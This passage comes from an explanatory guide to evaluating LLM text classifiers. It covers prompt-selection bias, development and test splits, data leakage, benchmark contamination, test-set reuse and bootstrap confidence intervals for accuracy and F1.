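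Researchers also copy labelled development texts into the prompt as examples. If they then score the prompt on the whole development set, the model can repeat the answers it was given. With 10 of 100 development texts in the prompt, a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.80 would score about 0.82. An automatic optimiser with access to the answers can inflate the score much more. Mitra and Mahmud tested this with 64 hearsay questions. Accuracy on them rose from 68.8% to 73.4% when the optimiser had no access to the questions, and to 95.3% when it did. This was a single run of an early version of their program, but the difference is far too large to be noise.

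Trying different models is also part of the search. A researcher who tries six models with three prompt styles, each with and without examples, has scored 36 configurations. Describing this as a comparison of three prompts would hide most of the search.

Changing the codebook, the document that defines the categories, creates another problem. McLaren and colleagues warn that if a researcher rewrites the model's instructions until they no longer match the human annotators' instructions, the model and the annotators are no longer doing the same task. If the researcher also relabels the texts under the new definitions, the reference labels may move closer to the model's answers, which raises the score without making the classifier more useful.

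Some classifiers return a probability, and the researcher chooses the threshold above which a text counts as positive. Trying twenty thresholds usually inflates the score less than trying twenty prompts, because neighbouring thresholds give almost every text the same label. If the scores at different thresholds had a correlation of 0.9, the best of twenty would average 0.82 in the earlier example instead of 0.85. The risk is greater for a rare category, where two or three positive texts can determine which threshold scores best.

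An *automatic prompt optimiser* is a program that has an LLM propose new prompts, scores them on development texts and keeps the best. It can try far more prompts than a person can. Gunes and colleagues describe a pipeline called HALC, whose developers tried over 1,500 candidate prompts. If 1,500 prompts all had a true accuracy of 0.80, and each pair's scores had a correlation of 0.5, the best would score nearly 0.90 on 100 texts.

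### Optimised prompts on new texts

As early as 2021, Perez, Kiela and Cho argued in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that studies claiming to need only a few labelled examples had used many more to choose their prompts. When they chose prompts with only the few examples, the results were barely better than with prompts chosen at random.

In recent experiments, Hu and Tang measured how much of an optimised prompt's gain remains on new texts. They had small Qwen models improve their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the program adopted the best one if it beat the current version on the development set. They then scored the result on 600 other texts. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' requests (Banking77) and solving school maths problems. They planned the main study in advance and ran each condition eight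 times.

The final development score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on new texts when there were 16 development texts, and 1 to 5 points above it when there were 256. In one condition with 16 texts, the development score on Banking77 rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on new texts fell by 0.6 points. Most of the real progress came early. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites in the exploratory runs improved on the current instruction, so the program was mostly choosing among rewrites that made the instruction worse.

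They also tested GEPA, an optimiser in which an LLM reads a prompt's failures and suggests revisions. The next table shows some of these results, along with Mitra and Mahmud's on the hearsay task. All gains are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Study and task | Development texts | Gain on development texts | Gain on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Tang: GEPA, question types | 16 | +38.8 | +19.2 |
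| Hu and Tang: GEPA, bank requests | 16 | +18.8 | +1.2 |
| Hu and Tang: GEPA from a strong prompt, question types | 16 | +25.0 | +1.6 |
| Hu and Tang: GEPA from a strong prompt, question types | 256 | +3.0 | +0.8 |
| Mitra and Mahmud: hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | 25 | +12.0 | −2.0 |
| Mitra and Mahmud: hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | 25 | +20.0 | +2.0 |

The 19-point gain on question types shows that optimisation can work. But a researcher who saw only the development scores could not have told that gain apart from the 25-point gain two rows below, almost none of which was real.

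A larger development set made GEPA's scores less inflated without improving its prompts. On question types, its gain on new texts was 18.5 points with 16 development texts and 19.0 with 256, in longer runs than those in the table. One likely reason is that each evaluation took less computation with 16 texts, so GEPA could try about ten times as many prompts. Another optimiser, MIPROv2, chose from roughly the same pool of instructions in both conditions, and gained 5.8 points with 16 texts and 11.4 with 256.

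Mitra and Mahmud's program revised 17 prompts, for tasks that also included maths and following instructions. The average gain was 7.9 points on development texts and 5.2 on test texts. Their hearsay results come from single runs on 49 test texts, where one answer changes the score by about two points, so neither test result in the table is distinguishable from no change.

The gap is smaller when the development set is large and the candidates resemble each other. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for eleven models on difficult maths and law questions. The best prompt's score on the questions used to choose it averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. Some of this gap may not be inflation, because the reference averages over several good prompts instead of taking only the best. An error of this size can still reverse a decision.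 In one of their four sets of comparisons, the best score and the reference agreed in only 15 of 44 cases on whether tuning had helped.

Small development sets also fail to separate good prompts from bad ones. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two prompts that both got 16 of 24 development examples right. On 120 new examples, their accuracy differed by more than eight points.

In *MAGE* (2026), prompts that GEPA had optimised on 30 examples scored 34.0% on 50 test questions, while the original prompt scored 62.4%. The winner's curse alone can't explain this 28-point gap, because it only makes a prompt look better than it is. The optimised prompts were actually much worse than the original on new questions.

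Most of these experiments used small or older models. Luck inflates the score less when the classifier is more accurate. At a true accuracy of 0.95, the best of twenty prompts on 100 texts would be inflated by about 3 points instead of 5, assuming a correlation of 0.5. But the true error rate is only 5%, so the classifier would still appear to make fewer than half the errors it really makes.

### How much configurations differ

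Researchers have reason to try many configurations because the results can differ considerably. McLaren and colleagues tested six open-weight models, with 20 to 72 billion parameters, on four tasks involving political texts. Average F1 across the tasks differed by more than 0.15 between the best and worst models, and a different model came first on each task. A researcher therefore can't avoid the search by using the model that did best in another study.

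Popular prompting advice was no more dependable. On a task about whether speeches present climate change as near or distant, telling Llama 3.1 that it was an expert political scientist lowered its F1 from 0.57 to 0.23, while asking it to reason step by step raised its F1 to 0.64. The same request lowered DeepSeek R1's F1 from 0.71 to 0.47 on a task about the tone of economic news. Adding examples raised DeepSeek R1's F1 on the climate task from 0.39 to 0.68 but made the two best models slightly worse on average. Averaged over all the models, the expert persona and step-by-step reasoning had almost no effect.

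Some of the variation on the climate task may be noise. The task had 1,037 sentences, but only about 15 belonged to its smallest category, and macro F1 gives that category as much weight as the others in the same question. A fall from 0.57 to 0.23 is hard to attribute to noise alone, but smaller differences may be noise.

Gunes and colleagues also found no simple rules when they had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sort titles of US congressional bills into policy topics. They tried every combination of category descriptions, clarifying notes and examples, each with five different numbers of titles per request, for 40 configurations per model. The first addition to a bare list of categories helped most. Further additions helped little and sometimes lowered F1. In more than half of the combinations, the usual practice of sending one title at a time was not the most accurate.

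A search is more worthwhile, and its result more trustworthy, when the candidates' true accuracies differ widely. Suppose a researcher uses 400 texts to compare models whose true accuracies have an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.06. With a correlation of 0.5, about 95% of the winner's lead would be real. If the researcher instead compares paraphrases of one prompt, with a standard deviation of only 0.01, the real share falls to a third. Choosing among very different models is therefore usually a better use of a development set than rewording a prompt.

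### When the choice changes a research finding

Researchers often use an LLM's labels to test a hypothesis, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. *Large Language Model Hacking* measures how often the choice of configuration, such as the model and prompt, leads to a wrong conclusion. It calls this *LLM hacking*, even when it is unintentional. The study covers 37 labelling tasks from the social sciences, 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. For each of 2,361 hypotheses, the researchers tested for a difference between two groups of texts, first with human labels and then with the labels from each configuration.

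The overall error rate is the average of the rate for hypotheses where the human labels showed a significant difference and the rate for those where they did not. It was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, because the human labels also come from a limited sample and errors were most common where the result with human labels was close to the threshold for significance.

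Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing among configurations. At least one configuration produced a significant difference in 94.4% of the cases where the human labels showed none. When the human labels did show a difference, at least one configuration hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. These high rates are unsurprising with about a hundred configurations per task, since individual models already produced false differences in 26% to 33% of cases. But even with only the seven best models, at least one configuration produced a false difference in 69.7% of cases.

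On one task, even a configuration with an F1 of 0.93 led to the wrong conclusion half the time. This can happen because F1 doesn't depend on which group of texts the errors fall in. Suppose the 200 texts of the running example are split evenly between two parties, with 20 positive texts each. If all 8 false positives are in the first party's texts and all 6 false negatives are in the second's, the classifier labels 28% of the first party's texts positive and 14% of the second's. That difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, although the true shares are equal and F1 is still 0.83.

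## Dividing labelled texts into development and test sets

Researchers can avoid the winner's curse in a reported score by choosing the configuration on some labelled texts and scoring it on others. A *two-way split* divides the texts into a development set and a test set. A *three-way split* also separates the texts used as examples in the prompt from those used to compare configurations, because a model can copy the label of any text in its prompt.

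### The order of the steps

McLaren and colleagues recommend the three-way split, which is standard in machine learning, to anyone who revises a prompt or codebook in response to results. The steps come in this order:

1. A program assigns every text at random to one of the three sets, before anyone who will work on the prompt reads any of them.
2. The researcher takes the prompt's examples from the first set, which can be small.
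3. The researcher compares models, prompts and thresholds on the second set, reading errors and revising as often as necessary.
4. The researcher freezes the configuration and records every part of it, including the exact model version.
5. The researcher runs the frozen configuration on the third set, the test set, once, and reports the score.

In small projects, the person who writes the prompt often labels the texts too and remembers the hard ones, which makes it difficult to keep the test texts from influencing the prompt. To avoid this, that person can label the test set after finalizing the prompt, without looking at the classifier's answers, or ask a colleague to label it.

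A purely random split may leave one set with too few positives. If the texts are already labelled, a program can shuffle and divide the positives and negatives separately, so that each set gets its proper share of both without anyone having to read the texts.

The third step needs a stopping point, because without one a researcher can keep revising the prompt until it overfits the development set. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance how well the classifier must agree with the reference labels, based on what they will use its labels for. In their example of students' goals, they expected about the same agreement from the model as four annotators with PhD-level expertise had reached, which was above 0.85.

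Trying the whole program on a few development texts before the final run can expose bugs, such as answers in an unexpected format. If a bug appears only on the test set, the researcher has to change the configuration after seeing test results. Freezing the configuration also depends on the model's provider. Fang and colleagues warn that companies may change a hosted model without notice, so the researcher should classify the full collection soon after the test.

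### Why the test score is not inflated

The test texts did not influence which prompt the researcher chose, so they are as likely to be unusually hard for it as unusually easy. If the frozen configuration has a true accuracy of 0.80, its score will average 0.80 over repeated random test sets, whether the researcher tried two prompts or two thousand. A single test score can still be too high or too low by chance, and a confidence interval accounts for that.

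Splitting the texts doesn't help if the texts change later, and it doesn't correct wrong labels. It can even hide them. For example, if the annotators consistently mark sarcastic insults as harmless, a researcher who sees the model's correct answers counted as errors in the development set may tell it to ignore sarcastic insults. The test labels contain the same mistake, so the test score rises although the classifier has become worse.

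### How to divide 300 texts

A larger test set gives a narrower confidence interval, while a larger development set makes it easier to find the best prompt. Suppose a researcher has 300 labelled texts and twenty prompts. The prompts' true accuracies average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and their scores correlate at 0.5. The usual 95% margin of error for accuracy on n test texts is 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / n). The Wilson formula, which Anglin finds more accurate on small samples, gives the same margins here to a tenth of a percentage point.

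| Test texts | Development texts | Margin for test accuracy | Standard error of the difference between two prompts | Chance of picking the better of two prompts 3 points apart | Average true accuracy of the best-scoring prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | ±7.8 points | 2.8 points | 86% | 82.6% |
| 150 | 150 | ±6.4 points | 3.3 points | 82% | 82.4% |
| 200 | 100 | ±5.5 points | 4.0 points | 77% | 82.2% |

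Moving 100 texts from development to testing narrows the margin by more than two points and lowers accuracy by just under half a point. Under these assumptions, the loss stays below 0.6 points however much the prompts differ in quality, because a wrong choice between nearly equal prompts lowers accuracy only slightly, and 100 texts are enough to tell very different prompts apart.

Using 200 texts for testing is therefore a good default. The palewi.re class similarly uses 67% of its labelled texts for testing, rather than the 33% common in projects that train a classifier, because an LLM classifier needs no training.

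Rare categories make both tasks harder. If 20% of the 300 texts are positive, a test set of 200 contains 40 positives, as in the running example. With a recall of 0.85, the Wilson margin is about ±11 points, compared with ±15 points for the 20 positives in a test set of 100. But a test set of 200 leaves only 20 positives for development, and the standard error of the difference between two prompts' F1 scores is then about six points.

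One remedy is to add likely positives to the development set only. This set doesn't have to be a random sample, because researchers don't report its score as the classifier's performance. They should still weight the texts when comparing prompts, as with any oversampled set.

### Leakage between the sets

*Leakage* occurs when information that won't be available for new texts helps the classifier on the test texts. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected 22 papers that had found leakage, affecting 294 studies in 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers, covering 648 studies in 30 fields. In law, one review found problems in 156 of 171 studies.

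These totals don't show how common leakage is, because the list includes only reviews that found it. Leakage can invalidate a study's main finding. Kapoor and Narayanan examined four political science papers in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models did not perform substantively better.

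Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. They had trained models in mind, but each type has a counterpart for LLM classifiers.

| Type of leakage | How it could happen with an LLM classifier |
|---|---|
| No test set | The researcher reports F1 on the texts used to revise the prompt |
| Processing the sets together | The researcher copies rare positives to balance the data, then splits, so copies land in both sets |
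| Selecting features on both sets | The researcher uses all the labelled texts to decide which details, such as date or author, to include in the prompt |
| Duplicates | The same press release is in both sets |
| Illegitimate features | The texts include a moderator's removal notice, and the task is to detect posts that break the rules |
| Temporal leakage | The development texts are newer than the test texts, but the classifier is meant for future texts |
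| Dependence between the sets | Both sets contain posts by the same people, but the classifier is meant for new people |
| Sampling bias | The researcher drops ambiguous texts from the test set |

Duplicates do less harm with a prompted model than with a trained one. They matter mainly when the researcher has used one copy as an example in the prompt or edited the prompt so that the model classifies that copy correctly.

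To find duplicates, a researcher can remove differences in capitals, spacing and links, then search for identical texts and for texts that share long runs of words. All copies of a text should go into the same set. Deleting the extra copies also prevents leakage, but it changes the mix of texts if the collection has many reposts.

Texts by the same author can cause leakage even if none of them are copies. Suppose one user with many posts in the development set always adds "just kidding" to insults. Instructing the model about that phrase may help it classify the same user's test posts, but almost nobody else's. Splitting by author solves this problem. A program randomly assigns each author, with all of their texts, to one of the sets. The same applies to documents that a researcher has cut into sentences, such as party manifestos.

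If the classifier will be used on texts from new authors, the test set should contain only authors who are absent from the development set. A random split of speeches gives a valid estimate of performance when the classifier will sort the remaining speeches of the same members of parliament. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise accept dependence between training and test samples when the claim is about data with the same dependence. If the test set has few authors, its confidence interval should also be wider than one calculated as if the texts were independent.

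If a classifier will be used to classify future texts, the most recent texts should form the test set. The score then includes some of the effect of changes in language and topics over time.

### Test texts in the model's pretraining data

Researchers can't control what a company used to train its model, however they split their labelled texts. If the training data included the test texts and their labels, the model may reproduce memorised labels instead of inferring them from the texts. This is called *contamination*, and it is mainly a risk with published test sets.

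*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports direct evidence from four *base models*, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if it was absent from the input and the model reproduced all of it with its reference answer, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing.

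ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, and 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced none of OpenBookQA and 9% of HumanEval. When the researchers marked every leaked answer wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. This correction is probably too harsh, since a model could solve some leaked questions without having seen them. But the strict matching rule also misses questions that a model has learned but doesn't reproduce.

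How much contamination raises a model's score depends on how often the test appears in the training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small models on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The largest had only 344 million parameters, so far fewer copies may be enough to raise the scores of current models.

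*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) tested 12 models on 16 classification datasets and checked how often a model beat the *majority baseline*, the accuracy of always giving the most common label. Models beat it significantly more often on datasets published before their training data was collected than on datasets published afterwards. The newer datasets were not harder for conventionally trained classifiers, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the difference. Current models are much more capable, but comparing scores on older and newer texts is still a useful check for contamination.

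One of the newer datasets, about statements by the US central bank's policy committee, was an exception. Later versions of GPT-3 did well on it even though it was officially released after their training data was collected. Li and Flanigan suspect that the dataset's creators had run it through GPT-3 before its release, and that OpenAI then trained on their submissions. Researchers who use a hosted model should therefore check whether the provider trains on submitted data, and should not send the model the reference labels of the test texts.

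A researcher who draws test texts from their own collection and has people label them is unlikely to test a model on labels it saw in training. The model may have read the texts, but it can't have learned labels that didn't exist when its training ended. The labels should stay off the internet until the evaluation is over.

### Using a test set more than once

Suppose the researcher in the running example sees the F1 of 0.83 and reads the six positive texts that the classifier missed, four of which are sarcastic. The researcher adds a sentence about sarcasm to the prompt and runs the test again. The classifier now finds those four, and F1 rises to 76/86, or 0.88.

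The 0.88 is a development score, because a single correction has turned the test set into a development set. The researcher wrote the sentence in response to these four texts, so the classifier's success on them is little evidence that it will recognise sarcasm elsewhere. The researcher can report the original prompt with its score of 0.83, or label new test texts for the revised prompt. Reporting the revised prompt with the 0.83 would also be wrong, since that score belongs to the original prompt.

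Reusing test texts inflates the score even if nobody reads the errors. If a researcher runs two equally good prompts on the 200 texts and keeps the one that scores higher, its F1 will be about two points too high on average, assuming the two scores have a correlation of 0.5. The same applies to the three models in the palewi.re class, so anyone who picks the best of them needs new texts to measure its performance.

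#### A reusable hold-out

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a way to use a test set, or *hold-out*, many times. The researcher can read the development set freely but can only query the test set through a program called Thresholdout. For each configuration, the program does the following:

1. It calculates the score on the development set and on the test set.
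2. It compares the gap between the two scores with a threshold, such as 0.04, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the development score. The researcher learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the test score with random noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

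The noise that Thresholdout adds to its answers keeps any single test text from affecting them much, so the researcher can't adapt the configuration to individual texts. Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this with 10,000 test items that had random labels, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. An analyst who used an ordinary test set both to select features and to score the result got an accuracy above 63%. Thresholdout prevented this error. Dwork and colleagues add that neither cross-validation nor the bootstrap would have prevented it, because the analyst would still have used the same data for both purposes.

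Thresholdout is impractical with a few hundred texts. For twenty configurations, an error of at most 0.10 and the smallest possible budget, their theorem requires over a million test texts. Their demonstration used looser settings than the proof requires, but those would fail here too, because with 100 development texts and 200 test texts, a prompt with an accuracy of 0.80 gets two scores that differ by more than 0.04 about 40% of the time by chance. The method better suits organisations that run large public benchmarks.

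#### What happened to ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same public test images for about a decade, and many suspected that the scores had become meaningless. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was lower on the new test sets than on the originals, by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10.

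Overfitting to the old test sets was probably not the main cause of the drop in accuracy. The ranking of models hardly changed, and models with higher scores on the old images lost less accuracy on the new ones. Each additional point on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. If overfitting were the main cause, later models should have lost the most, because they had had more opportunity to overfit. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

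*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) explains part of this by the similarity of the models. Similar models make many of the same errors, so their scores are highly correlated and the highest score owes less to luck. Test set size also matters, and ImageNet scores came from 50,000 images. If 1,000 equally good models had an accuracy of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.5, the best score would be inflated by 0.4 percentage points on 50,000 images but by 6.5 on 200 texts, so ImageNet's history does not justify reusing a small test set.

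Recent results for language models are less reassuring. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two models on 89 programming tasks from a known benchmark and on versions with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the changed versions, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops alone don't prove overfitting, since Recht and colleagues saw similar ones from slightly harder images. Stronger evidence comes from another benchmark whose grading rules are partly hidden from the model. Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so on only 1. Some of these may be good guesses, but guessing wouldn't easily explain the increase.

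### When there are too few texts to split

With only 100 labelled texts, splitting them in half would leave 50 for testing, and an accuracy of 0.80 would have a margin of error of ±11 points. A researcher could instead use all 100 for both choosing and testing, or for testing alone.

#### Nested cross-validation

*Nested cross-validation* repeats the choice several times and always tests the winner on texts that played no part in choosing it. For twenty prompts and 100 texts, it works like this:

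1. Write all twenty prompts without looking at the 100 texts. Run each prompt on every text and save the answers.
2. Divide the texts at random into five groups of 20, keeping duplicates together, and authors too if the classifier will meet new ones.
3. Set one group aside and find the prompt with the best score on the other 80 texts.
4. Take that prompt's answers for the 20 texts set aside.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other groups. Every text now has one answer from a prompt that it did not help to choose.
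6. Calculate accuracy or F1 once from the 100 answers.
7. Choose the final prompt using all 100 texts, and report the score from step 6 as the estimate of its performance.

If the choice involves fitting something, such as selecting examples for the prompt, step 3 needs its own round of cross-validation within the 80 texts, which is why the method is called nested cross-validation.

Ordinary cross-validation doesn't help with fixed prompts, because averaging a prompt's accuracy over the five groups gives its accuracy on all 100 texts. The winning prompt's accuracy would be as inflated as before. With the twenty prompts from the 300-text example, nested cross-validation would give about 0.82 on average, close to the winner's true accuracy, instead of the inflated 0.865, with a margin of roughly ±8 points.

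The estimate applies to the method of choosing rather than to any single choice, since different groups may lead to different choices. A program has to make the choice, because a person revising prompts by hand can't forget the errors they read in four groups when one of those groups becomes the test set. An automatic prompt optimiser has to start from scratch for each group.

#### Using the annotators' codebook unchanged

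McLaren and colleagues suggest another solution, which is to give the model exactly the codebook that the annotators used. Nobody then adapts the instructions to the labelled texts. They write that researchers can "sidestep this problem" in this way and do without a separate test set.

If the researcher has already chosen one model and one set of sampling settings, all 100 texts can serve as the test set. The test set must not include examples from the codebook or texts that the annotators discussed while writing it.

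The claim fails if the researcher also uses the labelled texts to choose a model. In their own workflow, McLaren and colleagues tell researchers to run several models on a few hundred labelled texts and keep the best. They also list model selection among the decisions that can lead to overfitting. If six models all had a true accuracy of 0.80 and their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the best score on 300 texts would average 0.82. In the running example, with only 40 positives, the best F1 among six equally good models would average 0.87 instead of 0.83.

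The inflation is smaller when the models differ widely in accuracy. If accuracies varied as much as average F1 did among McLaren and colleagues' six models, the winner's score on 300 texts would be about half a point too high. But their top two models, GPT OSS and Qwen 3, were practically tied, and choosing between two tied models inflates the winner's score by about one point.

A researcher who wants to compare several models with an unchanged codebook can use nested cross-validation. The models are fixed in advance and a program can select the best one, so the method needs no additional labels or model runs.

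## How the bootstrap produces a standard error and an interval

A held-out test set removes the winner's curse, but its score still depends on which texts happened to be in it. The most direct way to measure this variation would be to draw and label hundreds of new test sets, but that would be too expensive. The *bootstrap*, which Efron (1979) introduced in *Bootstrap Methods*, instead draws samples from the test set the researcher already has.

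In the running example, 17% of the 200 texts are true positives, 3% are false negatives, 4% are false positives and 76% are true negatives. The shares in the population are unknown, and these are the best available estimates. The bootstrap treats the population as if it had exactly these shares and measures how much a score would vary between samples of 200 texts. Hesterberg (2014) points out in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* that statisticians make the same kind of substitution whenever they use a sample's standard deviation in place of the population's, while the bootstrap substitutes the sample's whole distribution.

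### The steps

1. Make a table with one row per test text, containing its reference label and the model's label.
2. Draw n rows at random *with replacement*, where n is the number of test texts. This is one *resample*.
3. Calculate the score on the resample in the same way as on the original table.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and save every score. The number of repetitions is usually written B.
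5. Calculate the standard deviation of the B scores. This is the *bootstrapped standard error*.

In pseudocode, with B = 10,000:

```
set the random seed
repeat for b = 1 to 10000:
    rows = 200 random row numbers from 1 to 200, repeats allowed
    score[b] = F1(reference[rows], model[rows])
standard_error = standard deviation of score
interval = 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of score
```

"With replacement" means that the program can draw the same row more than once. A resample of 200 rows contains about 127 different texts on average. Without replacement, every resample would contain the same 200 texts and have the same score.

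The program has to draw each text's reference label and model label together. If it drew them separately, it would pair the model's label for one text with the reference label for another. Accuracy in the running example would then average about 0.67, the agreement expected by chance.

The bootstrap doesn't require the model to classify anything again. Ten thousand resamples of 200 rows contain two million rows, but they all reuse the 200 answers the model gave in the test. Researchers should therefore save every answer. *Spark-LLM-Eval*, an evaluation tool described by Mitra (2026), stores the model's responses and has a "replay" mode that calculates new scores from them without contacting the model. The same resamples can be used for accuracy, precision, recall and F1.

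For a two-category classifier, these scores depend only on the four counts in the confusion matrix, so the program can draw 200 cells instead of 200 texts, choosing "true positive" with probability 0.17 and so on. Anglin uses this shortcut in simulations. A reader can also use it to bootstrap a published score when the paper gives the four counts but not the texts.

The procedure assumes that the texts are independent. If several texts share an author, the program has to resample authors instead.

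### The standard error of accuracy

Accuracy is a useful first case because the answer is known without simulation. Efron's simplest example is a sample of zeros and ones, and accuracy is the average of such a sample if each right answer counts as 1 and each wrong one as 0. Every draw in a resample is then a 1 with probability p, the accuracy on the test set, and the standard deviation of the resampled accuracies is

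√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.93 × 0.07 / 200) = 0.018.

A simulation with 10,000 resamples gives the same figure to within about 0.0001. The bootstrap isn't necessary for this standard error, but running it on accuracy first is a good test of the code. A result far from 0.018 would indicate a bug, such as labels separated from their predictions.

The middle 95% of the resampled accuracies run from about 0.895 (21 errors) to 0.965 (7 errors). Accuracy on 200 texts changes only in steps of 0.005, so the ends of this interval do too.

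### The standard error of F1

The standard error formula for accuracy doesn't apply to F1, because F1 isn't a simple proportion of the texts. The bootstrap can estimate the standard error of F1 without a new formula. The table shows the original counts and three possible resamples.

| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 34 | 6 | 8 | 152 | 0.930 | 0.829 |
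| Resample 1 | 31 | 7 | 10 | 152 | 0.915 | 0.785 |
| Resample 2 | 37 | 5 | 7 | 151 | 0.940 | 0.860 |
| Resample 3 | 33 | 4 | 9 | 154 | 0.935 | 0.835 |

Over thousands of resamples, the standard deviation of F1 is about 0.046 and the mean is about 0.828, slightly below the original 0.829. The score to report is still 0.829. The resampled scores vary around the original test set's score, so averaging them adds no information about the population and, as Hesterberg explains, would double any bias in the original score.

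A formula for F1 also provides a check. In *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023) start from the texts that F1 uses, which are all except the true negatives. There are v = TP + FP + FN of these, or 48 in the example. The share that are true positives is F* = 34/48, or 0.708. This is an ordinary proportion, so its standard error is √(0.708 × 0.292 / 48), or 0.066.

F1 can be calculated from F* alone, as 2F*/(1 + F*). The *delta method* treats this curve as a straight line near the observed value and multiplies the standard error by the line's slope. The slope is 2/(1 + F*)², or 0.685, so the standard error of F1 is 0.685 × 0.066, or 0.045. Written in terms of F1, the formula is

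standard error of F1 = √(F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1)² / (2v)).

With F1 = 0.829 and v = 48, the formula again gives 0.045. The bootstrap's 0.046 is slightly larger because the formula leaves out the bend in the curve and treats v as fixed, while v, the number of texts that are not true negatives, varies between resamples.

F1 is therefore about two and a half times as uncertain as accuracy on the same 200 texts, because it depends on only 48 of them and each of those counts for more. One more missed positive would have lowered F1 by 0.014, and one more false alarm would have lowered it by 0.010. Either error would have lowered accuracy by only 0.005. Adding 10,000 easy negatives, all classified correctly, would reduce the standard error of accuracy to 0.0004 but leave the standard error of F1 at about 0.045.

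### Four intervals from the same resamples

There are several ways to turn the resampled scores into a 95% confidence interval. In the formulas below, SE is the bootstrapped standard error, and L and U are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled scores. The last three columns are for the F1 of 0.829. The third decimal place can differ slightly from run to run.

| Interval | Formula | Result | Distance below 0.829 | Distance above 0.829 |
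|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | score ± 1.96 × SE | 0.739 to 0.919 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Percentile | L to U | 0.730 to 0.909 | 0.099 | 0.080 |
| Basic | 2 × score − U to 2 × score − L | 0.750 to 0.929 | 0.080 | 0.099 |
| BCa | two adjusted percentiles | 0.722 to 0.905 | 0.107 | 0.076 |

All four intervals are about 0.18 wide, but they extend different distances above and below the score. One reason to want the longer side below the score is that the standard error of F1 depends on the true F1. With 48 texts in the formula, it would be 0.056 if the true F1 were 0.74 and 0.030 if it were 0.92. A classifier with a true F1 of 0.74 could therefore quite easily score 0.829 by luck, whereas one with a true F1 of 0.92 would rarely score so low.

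#### Normal

The *normal interval* extends equally far on both sides of the estimate, even when the bootstrap distribution is skewed. It can also extend past 1. With 198 of 200 answers correct, the interval for accuracy runs from 0.976 to 1.004.

The normal interval also depends on the scale used to calculate it. The normal interval for F* is 0.580 to 0.837, which converts to 0.734 to 0.911 for F1. Calculating the interval directly for F1, with the delta-method standard error, gives 0.741 to 0.917. Neither interval is wrong, but a researcher could choose the scale that gives the higher lower limit. The percentile and BCa intervals don't have this problem, because converting their ends from F* to F1 gives the same interval as resampling F1 itself.

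#### Percentile

The *percentile interval* is the middle 95% of the resampled scores. It never extends below 0 or above 1, and in the example it correctly extends further below the estimate than above it. However, this asymmetry is usually too small. Hesterberg calculates that for the mean of skewed data, the percentile interval makes only about a third of the necessary correction.

#### Basic

The *basic interval* is the percentile interval reflected around the score. If resampled scores fall as much as 0.099 below the original score, the reasoning goes, the original score may be as much as 0.099 below the true one, so the interval should extend 0.099 above the original score. The interval extends too far up and not far enough down because this reasoning only works if scores vary by the same amount whatever the true F1 is, and they don't. It can also exceed 1, and would run up to 1.005 for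 198 correct answers out of 200. Hesterberg advises readers "don't use it in practice".

The names are easy to confuse. Hesterberg calls this interval "reverse percentile", and André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) give both names in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, but Anglin uses "basic percentile bootstrap" for the ordinary percentile interval. A report that uses the term "basic bootstrap" should therefore also give the formula or name the software function.

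#### BCa

*BCa* stands for "bias-corrected and accelerated". The BCa interval also runs between two percentiles of the resampled scores, but it replaces the 2.5th and 97.5th with percentiles calculated from the data. DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, give the formula:

percentile to use = Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)))

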